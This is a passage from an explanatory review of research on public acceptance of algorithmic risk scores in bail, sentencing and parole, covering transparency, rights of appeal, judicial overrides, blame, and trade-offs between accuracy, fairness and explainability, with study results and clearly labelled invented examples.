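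The University of Exeter's press release *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* claims that people favour AI where they think officials have too much discretion. Participants in the experiment were told how much discretion the council had, but were not asked whether they thought it was too much.

The right to appeal mattered more than how much of the decision a human made. Removing that right lowered the chance that participants chose a system by 9 percentage points for visas and by 11 or 12 for parking. An applicant can start an appeal to have the algorithm's decision corrected. Giving an administrator a 75% share of the decision doesn't give the applicant that control. For people in Alexander's position, a right to challenge the score might therefore win more approval than a general assurance that humans remain involved.

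Horvath and colleagues also tested whether human involvement makes up for secrecy. If it does, withholding information about the algorithm should reduce support less when humans make more of the decision. For visas, the reduction was the same or about one point larger at each level of human involvement, with a margin of error of about four points. The parking results did not suggest that human involvement compensates for secrecy either. Together with the Hamburg and bicycle results, this is fairly consistent evidence that human control does little to offset a lack of transparency.

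Visas are the better match for parole, because most participants would never apply for one and were judging a system that makes decisions about other people's lives. But being refused a visa is less serious than being kept in prison, and it is unclear what it means for an administrator to make 75% of a single decision. Participants may have thought that she decides three applications out of four, or that her opinion counts three times as much as the algorithm's, and neither is the same as being able to override the algorithm.

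### Do people blame a judge for overriding the score?

People may view a judge's discretion differently after she has used it and the case has ended badly. Suppose Reed's judge overrides the recommendation of weekly reporting and releases Reed without conditions, and Reed then seriously injures someone. The victim's family could point to a score in the file that the judge disregarded. If the judge had followed the recommendation, she could have blamed the tool.

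Some legal scholars and ethicists fear that judges will follow scores they doubt in order to avoid blame. Their blame hypothesis predicts that when a decision turns out badly, a judge will be blamed less if she followed the algorithm and more if she departed from it. If the hypothesis is correct, a legally advisory score can be nearly binding in practice.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested the hypothesis in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. Every participant read about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. One group read that the judge decided alone. The other six read that she got advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The advice was either probation, which she followed, or prison, which she overrode.

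The first study combined two representative American samples, of 923 and 1,842 people, who rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so their percentages are shares of the whole scale.

The judge who followed the algorithm received 9% more blame than the judge who decided alone, or about 0.8 points on the original scale. The judge who overrode it received about 6% more, or 0.5 points. The hypothesis was that following the algorithm would reduce blame. People did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. The source of the advice made no significant difference, so participants were not reacting to algorithms in particular. The advice had no detectable effect on whether people would vote for the judge.

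A second study, with 1,423 people, repeated three of the versions: a judge alone, a judge who follows the algorithm and a judge who overrides it. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, and they were not statistically significant. The safest reading is that an algorithm's advice barely changes how much people blame a judge. The small increases in the first study may be real, but they don't give judges a reason to follow or ignore a score.

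People with high trust in experts behaved partly as the hypothesis predicts, though the average doesn't show this. When the judge overrode the algorithm, those with the most trust blamed her about 33% more than those with the least. But only a minority trusted experts enough to blame her more than a judge who had received no advice. A judge who fears criticism from lawyers or academics might still have some reason to follow the score.

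The second study also suggests why following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Participants who read about a judge following it were more likely to think she should have relied more on her own judgement, and people who thought so blamed her more. The researchers estimate that this belief accounts for about 66% of the effect of following the algorithm, but that effect was very small and not statistically significant. The estimate, like the Dublin figures for respect, comes from a mediation analysis. In their comments, participants often stressed that judges have a duty to decide for themselves, with remarks such as "they hold the office".

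An important limit of the design is that every participant learned the release had ended in a death. In the invented court, the police later rearrested 105 of the 300 people with medium scores. If a judge waived reporting for all 300 and this did not affect their behaviour, she would be right about 195. Reactions to a story that always features one of the 105 are weak evidence of how people would judge her whole record.

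The experiment also did not include a judge who overrides the score to be harsher. If a judge detains a defendant whom the tool recommended releasing, nobody can prove that he would have stayed out of trouble, so there is no proven mistake to blame the judge for. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study this kind of error. Judges may therefore still feel safer being harsh than being lenient. Survey answers also cannot show what judges believe about blame, and a judge who wrongly expects to be blamed for an override may avoid making one.

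### Why a judge's freedom may matter little

Discretion had no clear effect in the Hamburg experiment, which may be partly because a judge had the final say in every version. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's comparison, the machine procedure scored 0.25 points below the human one. Giving an official the final say closed 0.20 points of that gap, even when the official usually followed the algorithm. If the final say provides most of the reassurance, a rule about how seriously the judge must take the score may seem minor.

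People may also assume that a judge will use her own judgement whatever the rules say. The participants who blamed a judge for relying on an algorithm seem to have expected her to do so.

People do care how much weight an algorithm gets when researchers ask them directly. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* reports three studies in which UK respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or experts. They preferred AI to advise these people rather than decide by itself. But a direct question invites people to take a position on something they might not notice in a longer scenario. These studies also compared AI with humans, whereas the Hamburg versions compared two ways for the same judge to use the same score.

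Distrust of officials is another possible reason. Some people want to limit a judge and others want her in charge, so their opinions may cancel out. In the visa experiment, Horvath and colleagues found signs of such a split. Among people who would rather deal with an administrator than use an app, support rose from 47% for systems with no human involvement to 54% for those with 75% human involvement. More human involvement did not increase support among people who preferred apps.

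Trust also seems to depend on which official is involved. For policing, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated an officer working alone no fairer than the machine. The researchers suspect that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had damaged trust in officers. For school admissions, participants rated a decision by a human board 0.45 points fairer than one by the machine.

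Adding an algorithm to an official's own analysis also helped most where people trusted the official least. It raised perceived fairness by 0.51 points for the police officer but by only 0.14 for the admissions board, which was not a significant increase. People may therefore like a mixed procedure partly because the software restrains the official. Someone who sees it that way would not be much reassured if a judge could freely ignore the score, but might accept an override if the judge had to give reasons. One of the former prisoners in California wanted parole commissioners to give reasons when they went against an AI assessment. No experiment seems to have tested whether requiring reasons raises approval of reoffending forecasts.

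## How much do transparency and discretion weigh against accuracy and fairness?

Courts that explain their risk scores or let judges depart from them may have to give something up, for example by choosing a simpler tool that makes more mistakes. Survey respondents can support either policy without facing that trade-off, so some researchers have made people choose between options that are better in one respect and worse in another. In most of these experiments, people gave up some transparency or some equality between groups for better forecasts. How much they value discretion is much less clear, because hardly any of the experiments varied it.

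### Crime, mistaken detention and equal error rates

The largest experiment included decisions about release before trial. Bansak and Paulson (2023), in *Public Opinion on Fairness and Efficiency for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, asked 9,030 Americans to choose between pairs of decision-makers for bail and for bank loans. Each profile stated whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm and gave three figures. For bail, these were the crime rate among defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants and the false positive rate for minority defendants. For loans, the default rate replaced the crime rate. The researchers derived a fourth measure from the two false positive rates:

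$$\text{unfairness} = |\text{FPR}_{\text{white}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{minority}}|$$

In a real court, lowering one of these figures often raises another. If the invented bail court detains only the high band, the police rearrest 22.5% of the people it releases (180 of 800). Detaining the medium band too cuts the rearrest rate to 15% (75 of 500) but raises the false positive rate from 11% to 39%. Someone who prefers the first policy accepts more crime so that the court detains fewer people who would not have been rearrested.

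The performance figures influenced choices substantially, and their relative weights were similar for bail and loans. Unfairness had only a limited effect, although many respondents had said fairness was their priority. Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward had also found that the public cares little about several factors that worry scholars.

Respondents may have cared about minority defendants even though unfairness had a limited effect on their choices. In an invented example, one decision-maker wrongly detains 20% of harmless white defendants and 30% of harmless minority defendants, while another wrongly detains 35% of both. The second has no gap between the groups, but the first wrongly detains a smaller share of each. A respondent might choose the first out of great concern for minority defendants, but the choice would count in the analysis as an effect of false positive rates, not of fairness.

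When the figures in the profiles were the same, respondents on average preferred a human to an algorithm. *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* (2024), a shorter account of the experiment, describes two groups of roughly equal size. One group believed that humans perform better in the real world and preferred them, while the other believed the opposite and preferred algorithms, though slightly less strongly. Some respondents may not have believed the figures.

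Bansak and Paulson's respondents did not hold algorithms to a stricter standard than humans, and gave each measure about the same relative weight for both. In the Toronto loan experiment, by contrast, participants judged a model more harshly than an analyst who performed equally well. They had to work out the model's quality from individual assessments, whereas Bansak and Paulson's respondents could read the error rates. Publishing comparable figures for judges and software might therefore lead people to evaluate them more evenly. Bansak and Paulson's experiment cannot show whether publishing the figures raises approval, because every profile included them.

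### When correcting bias has side effects

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans about a wider range of trade-offs. Each participant considered one of four scenarios. In the prison scenario, either a human or an automated system assessed a person's risk of reoffending, and the length of the person's sentence depended on that assessment. The table shows how many participants found each arrangement at least somewhat acceptable.

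| Scenario | Human assessment | Automated assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Prison sentences | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |
| Mortgages | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |

Automation lowered acceptance by 13 percentage points for prison sentences, compared with 26 for mortgages and 32 for hiring. But fewer than half the participants accepted even a human assessment in the prison scenario. Much of the opposition therefore seems directed at sentencing people for what they might do, whether a person or an algorithm makes the prediction. This supports the suspicion that Pew's 56% included many people who did not object to algorithms in particular. However, participants' comments suggest that they pictured the human assessor as an employee rather than a judge, which may have made human assessment less acceptable.

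The researchers then asked participants to choose between reducing the automated system's bias and avoiding some other harm. About 100 people answered each question about prison sentences, so the margins of error are up to 10 percentage points.

| Side effect of reducing bias | Chose less bias | Chose to avoid the side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate results | 20% | 80% |
| A system that is easier to tamper with | 40% | 60% |
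| Employees could learn whether the training data included a person's sensitive information | 63% | 37% |
| Employees could estimate the share of women in the training data | 73% | 27% |

Support for reducing bias ranged from 20% to 73%, depending on what had to be given up for it. It also depended on the setting. For mortgages, 60% put privacy ahead of reducing bias. The sensitive information there was whether a client belonged to a minority, whereas for prison sentences it was whether a prisoner was wealthy, which one participant thought was easy to find out anyway.

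The 80% who chose accuracy would not necessarily accept racial bias in sentencing. The researchers used hair colour to represent bias; the hiring system, for example, favoured brunettes. They also deliberately described the bias as "favouring" a group, and some participants thought that treating one group leniently did little harm to the others. The option with no bias also came with highly incorrect results, and few people would want a court to use such a system, even if its mistakes affected all groups equally.

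Many participants did not separate fairness from accuracy. One wrote that widespread inaccuracy would be "a greater injustice" than bias, and another worried that mistakes would keep an innocent person in prison longer. Some of Bansak and Paulson's respondents may have reasoned the same way when they said fairness was their priority and then chose the decision-maker with the fewest errors.

### Readable or accurate?

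A court might also have to choose between a tool that people can understand and one that predicts more accurately. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of this choice, with 2,475 people in the US and the UK.

In one study, 170 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for AI to be explainable in each of 20 uses. They were told to assume that the AI was accurate. Parole review received some of the highest ratings, with at least three-quarters of participants giving it a 5. Half the participants read about AI that makes recommendations to a human and half about AI that makes the decision itself, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. This is further evidence that leaving the decision to a human does little to reduce people's wish for transparency.

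Another study varied accuracy between 60% and 90%. Explanations became slightly less important to participants as accuracy rose, but the average rating never fell below 3.7. People wanted explanations from both more and less accurate systems, as long as they didn't have to give up anything to get them.

In two further studies, 112 and 1,344 Americans moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, they leaned towards accuracy, by 0.36 points in the smaller study and 0.32 in the larger. Both averages were only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many participants must have leaned towards explainability.

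People favoured accuracy even more when the stakes were higher, although this effect was extremely small in the larger study. Higher stakes also made explanations more important to people when they didn't have to give up accuracy to get them. These findings are compatible because people want more important decisions to be both correct and explained, but choose accuracy if they can have only one.

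The participants who used the slider judged five cases, which covered vaccines, hurricane relief, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on a flight. None involved parole or any other part of criminal justice. Hiring and insurance claims come closest to a reoffending forecast because both involve judging individuals on their records, but neither decision can send anyone to prison. Parole has high stakes, so people might favour accuracy there too. But a prisoner can use an explanation to challenge a mistake, so an explanation may be more valuable in a parole case than in one about a flight.

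The extremes of the slider also made accuracy more attractive than it would be in practice, because no reoffending forecast is completely accurate and an explanation of a tool that is never right is worthless. Nussberger and colleagues add that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have increased its appeal. Courts may not often have to choose between accuracy and transparency, since simple models of reoffending can predict about as well as complicated ones. An agency that defends a secret tool as more accurate should first show that a readable one is less accurate.

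### The price of openness in burglaries

A German experiment on predictive policing used more realistic options and estimated how much accuracy people would give up for transparency. In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 600 people on software that forecasts burglaries, then 2,661 more on either that software or software that predicts skin cancer. In each of ten choices, participants could pick either of two algorithms, which differed in four features, or no algorithm.

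| Feature | Levels in the first study |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Only the software company knows how it works; the police know its general logic; independent experts test it thoroughly |
| Involvement of those affected | None; they give opinions; they must consent |
| Burglaries predicted, out of 100 | 5; 10; 15 |
| Yearly cost per household | €6; €12; €18 |

Transparency made people more likely to choose an algorithm, but effectiveness mattered more. In the first study, participants valued letting the police know the algorithm's general logic as much as predicting another 4.5 burglaries out of 100. They preferred a secret algorithm on which nobody had been consulted to no algorithm if it cost €6 and predicted just 10 burglaries.

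In a study of policing software, thorough testing by independent experts raised approval no more than letting the police know the software's general logic. This is the closest available evidence on whether independent auditing raises approval of reoffending forecasts, which no available experiment tests directly. It suggests that auditing would help, but that people might be almost as satisfied with weaker oversight. But policing software rates places rather than people, and participants might want stricter checks on a tool that could keep someone in prison.

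For an algorithm that predicts only 5 burglaries, predicting another 4.5 would nearly double the number. So although König and colleagues conclude that people trade transparency away for small gains in effectiveness, one could equally conclude that people value transparency almost as much as doubling the algorithm's effectiveness.

### Why the weights change from one study to another

A feature can seem important in one experiment and minor in another even if people's preferences are the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that people judging a reoffending tool value each percentage point of accuracy at 1 unit and a published scoring table at 5 units. Two experiments vary both features but test different levels of accuracy.

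| Accuracy shown | Most that accuracy can add | Most that publication can add | Accuracy's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% or 70% | 5 units | 5 units | 50% |
| 60% or 80% | 20 units | 5 units | 80% |

One research team would report that accuracy and publication matter equally, and the other that accuracy matters four times as much as publication. But both teams would find that publication is worth 5 points of accuracy. Such trade-offs are therefore safer to compare between studies than rankings of importance.

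A feature's weight also depends on the other information in the profile. Suppose a third experiment does not mention accuracy, and participants guess that a court would publish its table only if the tool were good. If they expect a published tool to be 4 points more accurate, publication will appear to be worth 9 units instead of 5. If such guesses helped the federal developer in the Hamburg experiment, the developer's advantage would shrink once participants read that the two tools were equally accurate.

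How much accuracy people would give up for transparency can depend on how accurate the algorithm already is. In the second German study, some participants saw algorithms that caught 5, 10 or 15 cases out of 100, while others saw ones that caught 85, 90 or 95. Transparency was worth about 4 extra cases to people who saw the weak algorithms and more than 6 to people who saw the strong ones. König and colleagues suggest that each further case matters less when an algorithm already catches most of them. The public might therefore be more willing to give up some accuracy for transparency when an agency's tool is very accurate than when it is poor.

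### Performance and trust in the institution

Asking people to compare algorithms may exaggerate how much they care about performance. *Algorithms in the public sector* (Wenzelburger, König and colleagues, 2022) reports answers to more general questions from what appear to be the same 2,661 Germans. After seeing the examples, participants said how much they supported using such algorithms in policing or medicine, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

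Average support was 0.60 among participants who had seen weak policing algorithms and 0.63 among those who had seen strong ones. For skin cancer, the averages were 0.64 and 0.66. A difference of 80 percentage points in performance barely changed support, although 5 points mattered a great deal when participants compared two algorithms side by side. They probably didn't know what counts as good performance until they saw an alternative. The questions were also about algorithms in general, so participants may not have been thinking of the examples they had seen.

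The researchers found that trust in the institutions responsible mattered much more than performance. For policing, the institutions included parliament, the courts, the police and public administration. Support was 0.11 to 0.12 higher among people with the most trust than among those with the least, after the researchers controlled for other attitudes. For medicine, the difference was 0.15 to 0.17.

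This comparison has the same problem as the invented accuracy figures. It sets the whole range of trust, from none to complete, against the difference between weak and strong algorithms. Most people are not at either extreme. Trust in the policing group had a standard deviation of 0.23, so a typical difference in trust was associated with a difference in support of about

$$0.12 \times 0.23 \approx 0.03$$

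An ordinary difference in trust went with as large a difference in support as having the algorithm catch 90 burglaries out of 100 instead of 10. The medical figures are similar when compared in the same way. But the researchers randomly assigned only performance, so trust may not have caused the support. People who like the police may support anything the police use, or some third attitude may explain both answers.

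Two other attitudes may matter for courts. Unease about machines was most strongly related to support. In policing, the most uneasy people scored about 0.6 lower on support than the least uneasy. People who wanted government to be more open also supported policing algorithms less, by up to 0.15, but this wish made no difference to support for skin cancer algorithms. Wenzelburger and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about openness when the state can restrict their liberty. If so, transparency may matter more for parole than for medicine, although König and colleagues found similar exchange rates for policing and medicine.

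### Can accuracy make up for the loss of a judge?

None of these experiments shows how much accuracy people would give up to let a judge override a score. Bansak and Paulson compared humans with algorithms but did not include a judge who uses an algorithm. König and colleagues left out the choice between full automation and a human in charge because full automation was unrealistic in their cases. Haim and Yogev varied both accuracy and human involvement, but across many government programmes, not in court.

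A recent German survey suggests that a single figure for how people weigh these qualities against each other might be misleading. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 people to read about a dispute between a tenant and a landlord in which both sides get legal advice from AI and another AI tool then mediates in court without a human judge. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the benefits of each use outweighed the risks, and explained in their own words how they had weighed them. The averages were close to the midpoint, at 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for mediation.

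Mistakes by the AI were the most common worry for both uses. For mediation, the second most common was the lack of a human element, and the human role was also a central theme in participants' explanations of their ratings. Some wanted people to settle such disputes themselves, while others thought AI would be more neutral than a judge. Others would accept AI only under certain conditions, such as a human checking its work. One participant was happy for AI to assess the facts and help the parties settle, but wrote that in court "it is ultimately the judge who must decide".

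Someone with that view may not be willing to give up the judge for any gain in accuracy or speed. The usual analysis of a conjoint experiment assumes that enough of one good feature can make up for the lack of another. If half the public would give up a judge's final say for 2 points of accuracy and the other half would never give it up, an average trade-off would describe neither half. König and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for transparency, since some people may find a completely secret public algorithm unacceptable.

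The tenancy survey is only indirect evidence about reoffending forecasts. Everyone read the same story, so the researchers could not test whether adding a judge would raise ratings, and losing a rent dispute is much less serious than losing one's liberty. People who thought AI was fair were significantly more favourable to the AI in the story, but people who thought the German legal system was fair were not. Perhaps trust in an institution raises approval of a tool the institution uses, as in the policing survey, but not of one that replaces the institution. If so, trust in judges might raise approval of an advisory score more than approval of a binding one.

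Researchers could measure how much accuracy people would give up for discretion by asking them to choose between pairs of parole systems that differ in accuracy, openness and whether the board may override the score. They would have to state the accuracy of the final decisions as well as that of the score, because a board may override correct forecasts as well as mistaken ones. Otherwise, participants would have to guess whether the overrides made decisions more or less accurate.

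## Do officials use their discretion well enough to justify public approval?

Letting judges override a risk score benefits the public more if their overrides are usually right. Survey respondents can only guess how often that is, but researchers have studied real decisions about bail, sentencing and parole supervision. In the largest study of bail overrides, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it, though a few did better. In one Wisconsin county, however, requiring the judge to follow the tool would probably have led to worse decisions than the judge's own.

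### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a defendant's first hearing, a judicial officer chose between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a random half of the hearings, the officer and the lawyers received the assessment's scores and an advisory recommendation based on them.

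In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. They could work out the tool's recommendation even where the judge had not seen it.

| Judge's decision | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

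The judge overrode the advice in 24.5% of the cases in which she saw it, the sum of the last two figures on the right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of the research, *Man and Machine* (2026), reports 70% agreement in the group that saw the advice, but that figure fits the group that did not. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, because she would have made most of the same decisions anyway.

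It is harder to tell whether the overrides were right. Researchers can see whether a defendant released on a signature bond later commits a crime, but they cannot see what a defendant given cash bail would have done without it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) compares this to lending, where nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

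Random assignment gets around part of the problem. Two large random groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If fewer of these people receive one when the judge sees the tool, she must be requiring cash bail from more of them. The change in the share of wrong decisions is therefore

$$\Delta\text{errors} = (r_1 - r_0) - (s_1 - s_0)$$

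Here $r$ is the share of all defendants who get a signature bond and reoffend, and $s$ is the share who get one and do not reoffend. The subscripts 1 and 0 stand for hearings with and without the tool.

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants (all figures here are invented). Without the tool, the judge grants 700 signature bonds, and 140 of the recipients reoffend. With the tool, she grants 650, and 120 reoffend. She makes 20 fewer mistakes of excessive leniency, but 30 fewer people who would not reoffend receive a signature bond (530 instead of 560), so her total mistakes rise by 10.

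In the real trial, the recommendation did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also found no evidence that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at recognising when the recommendation was wrong.

But a binding recommendation would probably have been worse. The tool was harsher than the judge and would have required unnecessary cash bail more often, especially from non-white defendants. Whether the judge is preferable depends on how bad one considers each kind of mistake. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found her clearly preferable if requiring bail unnecessarily is at least 1.63 times as bad as not requiring it from someone who then fails to appear. For violent crime, she was preferable even if unnecessary bail is only 0.35 times as bad as missing a violent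 offender. Violent offences followed only 5% of the cases, so a harsh tool burdens many people who would not have committed one for each violent offender it catches.

The analysis used interim data, but the trial's final report was no more encouraging about the tool. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the judge saw the assessment, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Yet there was new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% without it. There was also no significant difference in violence, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

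Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons: the scores separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly, and bail may have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If the second explanation is right, even a judge who used her discretion perfectly could hardly have reduced crime by setting bail, though her choices would still matter to defendants who could not afford to pay.

### The few judges who beat the algorithm

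Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared many judges' bail decisions in an American city. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The study covered 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so only about six were in the successful group. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Both groups considered information other than the score, but the successful judges apparently chose more useful information.

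This differs from Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool. Both results may be right, because the tools and courts were different. A judge may find it easy to improve on a tool that recommends bail too often, but hard to improve on one with a better cut-off.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues that helps explain why judges make poor forecasts. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They tended to give the current charge too much weight, releasing high-risk people charged with minor offenses and jailing low-risk people charged with serious ones. In simulations, following an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%, but judges often don't follow algorithms' recommendations.

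Public pressure can make judges follow a tool more closely without improving results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, they became much more likely to follow the tool's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial changed little. Voters who want judges to use discretion well may only encourage them to be stricter during a campaign.

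Recommendations can also make judges more lenient. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change how much a decision could hurt the judge. A judge may expect a lenient recommendation to protect her from blame, though the experiments on blame suggest it would not.

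### When judges have other aims

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and expected violent offenders to serve longer sentences. The state adopted risk assessment because legislators wanted to free up prison space by keeping low-risk, nonviolent offenders out, according to *Assessing Risk*, an article in *Judicature*.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores affected sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. An earlier version of the paper reported longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores. It also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

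Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, such as being lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high risk scores. This looks like a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, but judges have long shown young people mercy because they consider them less blameworthy. The Californians who thought age should matter less in bail decisions might approve. Many people may therefore support an override that does not improve the forecast.

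Race is much harder to defend than youth as a reason for departing from a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Black defendants in Virginia received longer sentences relative to the recommendations, which may indicate bias. The discretion that let judges be lenient with young defendants may also have let them treat Black defendants more harshly.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The simulation assumed that people whom judges imprisoned would, if released, have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had noticed real signs of danger that the score missed, the increase in reoffending would have been larger than simulated.

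Some judges barely use the risk prediction tools they are given. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). Judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new sentencing tool, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". Pruss attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to local customs about background reports, changes that had weakened the tool and poor communication with judges. Legal discretion may make little practical difference in such courts, because judges decide much as they would without a score.

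Older studies are somewhat more favourable to risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Viljoen and colleagues' analysis of 22 observational studies, in which risk tools were associated with less imprisonment (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). If 40% of people would otherwise reoffend, an odds ratio of 0.85 would mean a fall to about 36%. But more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the tools may not have caused these reductions.

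### Parole officers who add supervision

Some of the best evidence for discretion comes from Georgia. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole officers there who decide how closely to supervise people after release. A score of 1 to 5 leads to a recommendation of standard supervision, 6 to 8 high supervision, and 9 or 10 specialised supervision, but officers may choose a different level.

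The researchers focused on 8,352 people whose scores were near the cut-offs between levels.

| Officer's decision | People | Rearrested within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose closer supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose lighter supervision | 941 | 63% |

These rates alone do not show that the overrides caused any difference, because officers may have chosen people who were already more or less likely to be rearrested. The researchers therefore used what they describe as random assignment of officers to parolees. If chance determines whether a parolee gets a strict or lenient officer, any difference in rearrests between the two groups is more likely to result from the supervision. In this analysis, closer supervision reduced reoffending, while lighter supervision had no significant effect.

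The officers may deserve less credit than this suggests, because closer supervision might have reduced rearrests for almost anyone near a cut-off, however well the officers recognised who needed it. A better test of their judgement would compare the people they chose with similar people randomly assigned to closer supervision.

The lenient overrides are perhaps more promising. Where the tool recommended high supervision, 61.5% of the people who received a lighter level were rearrested, compared with 64% of those whose officers followed the recommendation. If lighter supervision does no harm in these cases, officers can save time and leave parolees freer. But the difference is not statistically significant, and lighter supervision could still increase crime modestly.

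Officers may also have overridden the tool unequally by race. Black people made up 65% of those who received closer supervision than recommended, compared with 57% of those for whom officers followed the tool. People in the first group also had more arrests for violence, which may explain some or all of the difference. The study was a working paper, and Powell worked for the department that supervised the parolees.

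### Can people forecast reoffending in a laboratory?

Officials may override a score for reasons other than risk, so laboratory studies usually ask people only to predict reoffending. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, 400 online participants each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) report in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that the participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

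Lin and colleagues repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got similar results under similar conditions. But algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each prediction whether they had been right. Dressel and Farid had given their participants this feedback immediately.

Judges rarely get such feedback. Reed's judge may not hear for months whether Reed has reoffended, if she hears at all, and she can never learn what a detained defendant would have done. A court could send judges regular reports on the people they released, but these would reveal only the mistake of releasing someone who reoffends. In the experiments, algorithms also forecast better than people when both received more information about each defendant, which casts doubt on the idea that judges will forecast well just because they know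 more.

Advice from an algorithm helps people somewhat, but they often use it poorly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in a bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing a machine's advice. In the other 93%, the advice must often have matched what they already thought, so they were not necessarily ignoring it.

In another experiment, by Green and Chen, people who received algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race. Even a tool that treats two groups alike may therefore have unequal effects once people interpret its advice.

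Professionals may do better than the online participants in most of these studies. Portela and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, tested a version of RisCanvi, the risk assessment tool that the Catalan prison service uses. Their participants included members of the public, students and people who use RisCanvi at work. Algorithmic support made predictions more accurate in every group, but the gain was statistically significant only for the students and professionals.

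In discussions afterwards, the professionals said they would not want a fully automated system. They saw the tool as useful for training, for making assessments more consistent and for checking difficult cases. Survey respondents who want software to inform a human decision hold a similar view. But people have a reason to oppose automating their own jobs, so the professionals' preference is not strong evidence that their judgement improves on the tool.

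### Explanations for the person who decides

Explanations can help a defendant challenge a score, and they might also help an official recognise a bad one. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 48 Americans who were not experts to decide whether to grant parole to people whose profiles were built from COMPAS data. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was and which facts contributed to the bias.

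The researchers then compared each participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates. The gap became much smaller when participants saw the chart, and the researchers concluded that the chart had made them fairer. But the number of decisions also increased from one condition to the next, and small samples produce large gaps by chance, so the gap could have shrunk even if the chart had no effect. For example, someone who judges four Black and four white candidates and makes one more mistake in one group than in the other has a gap of 25 percentage points.

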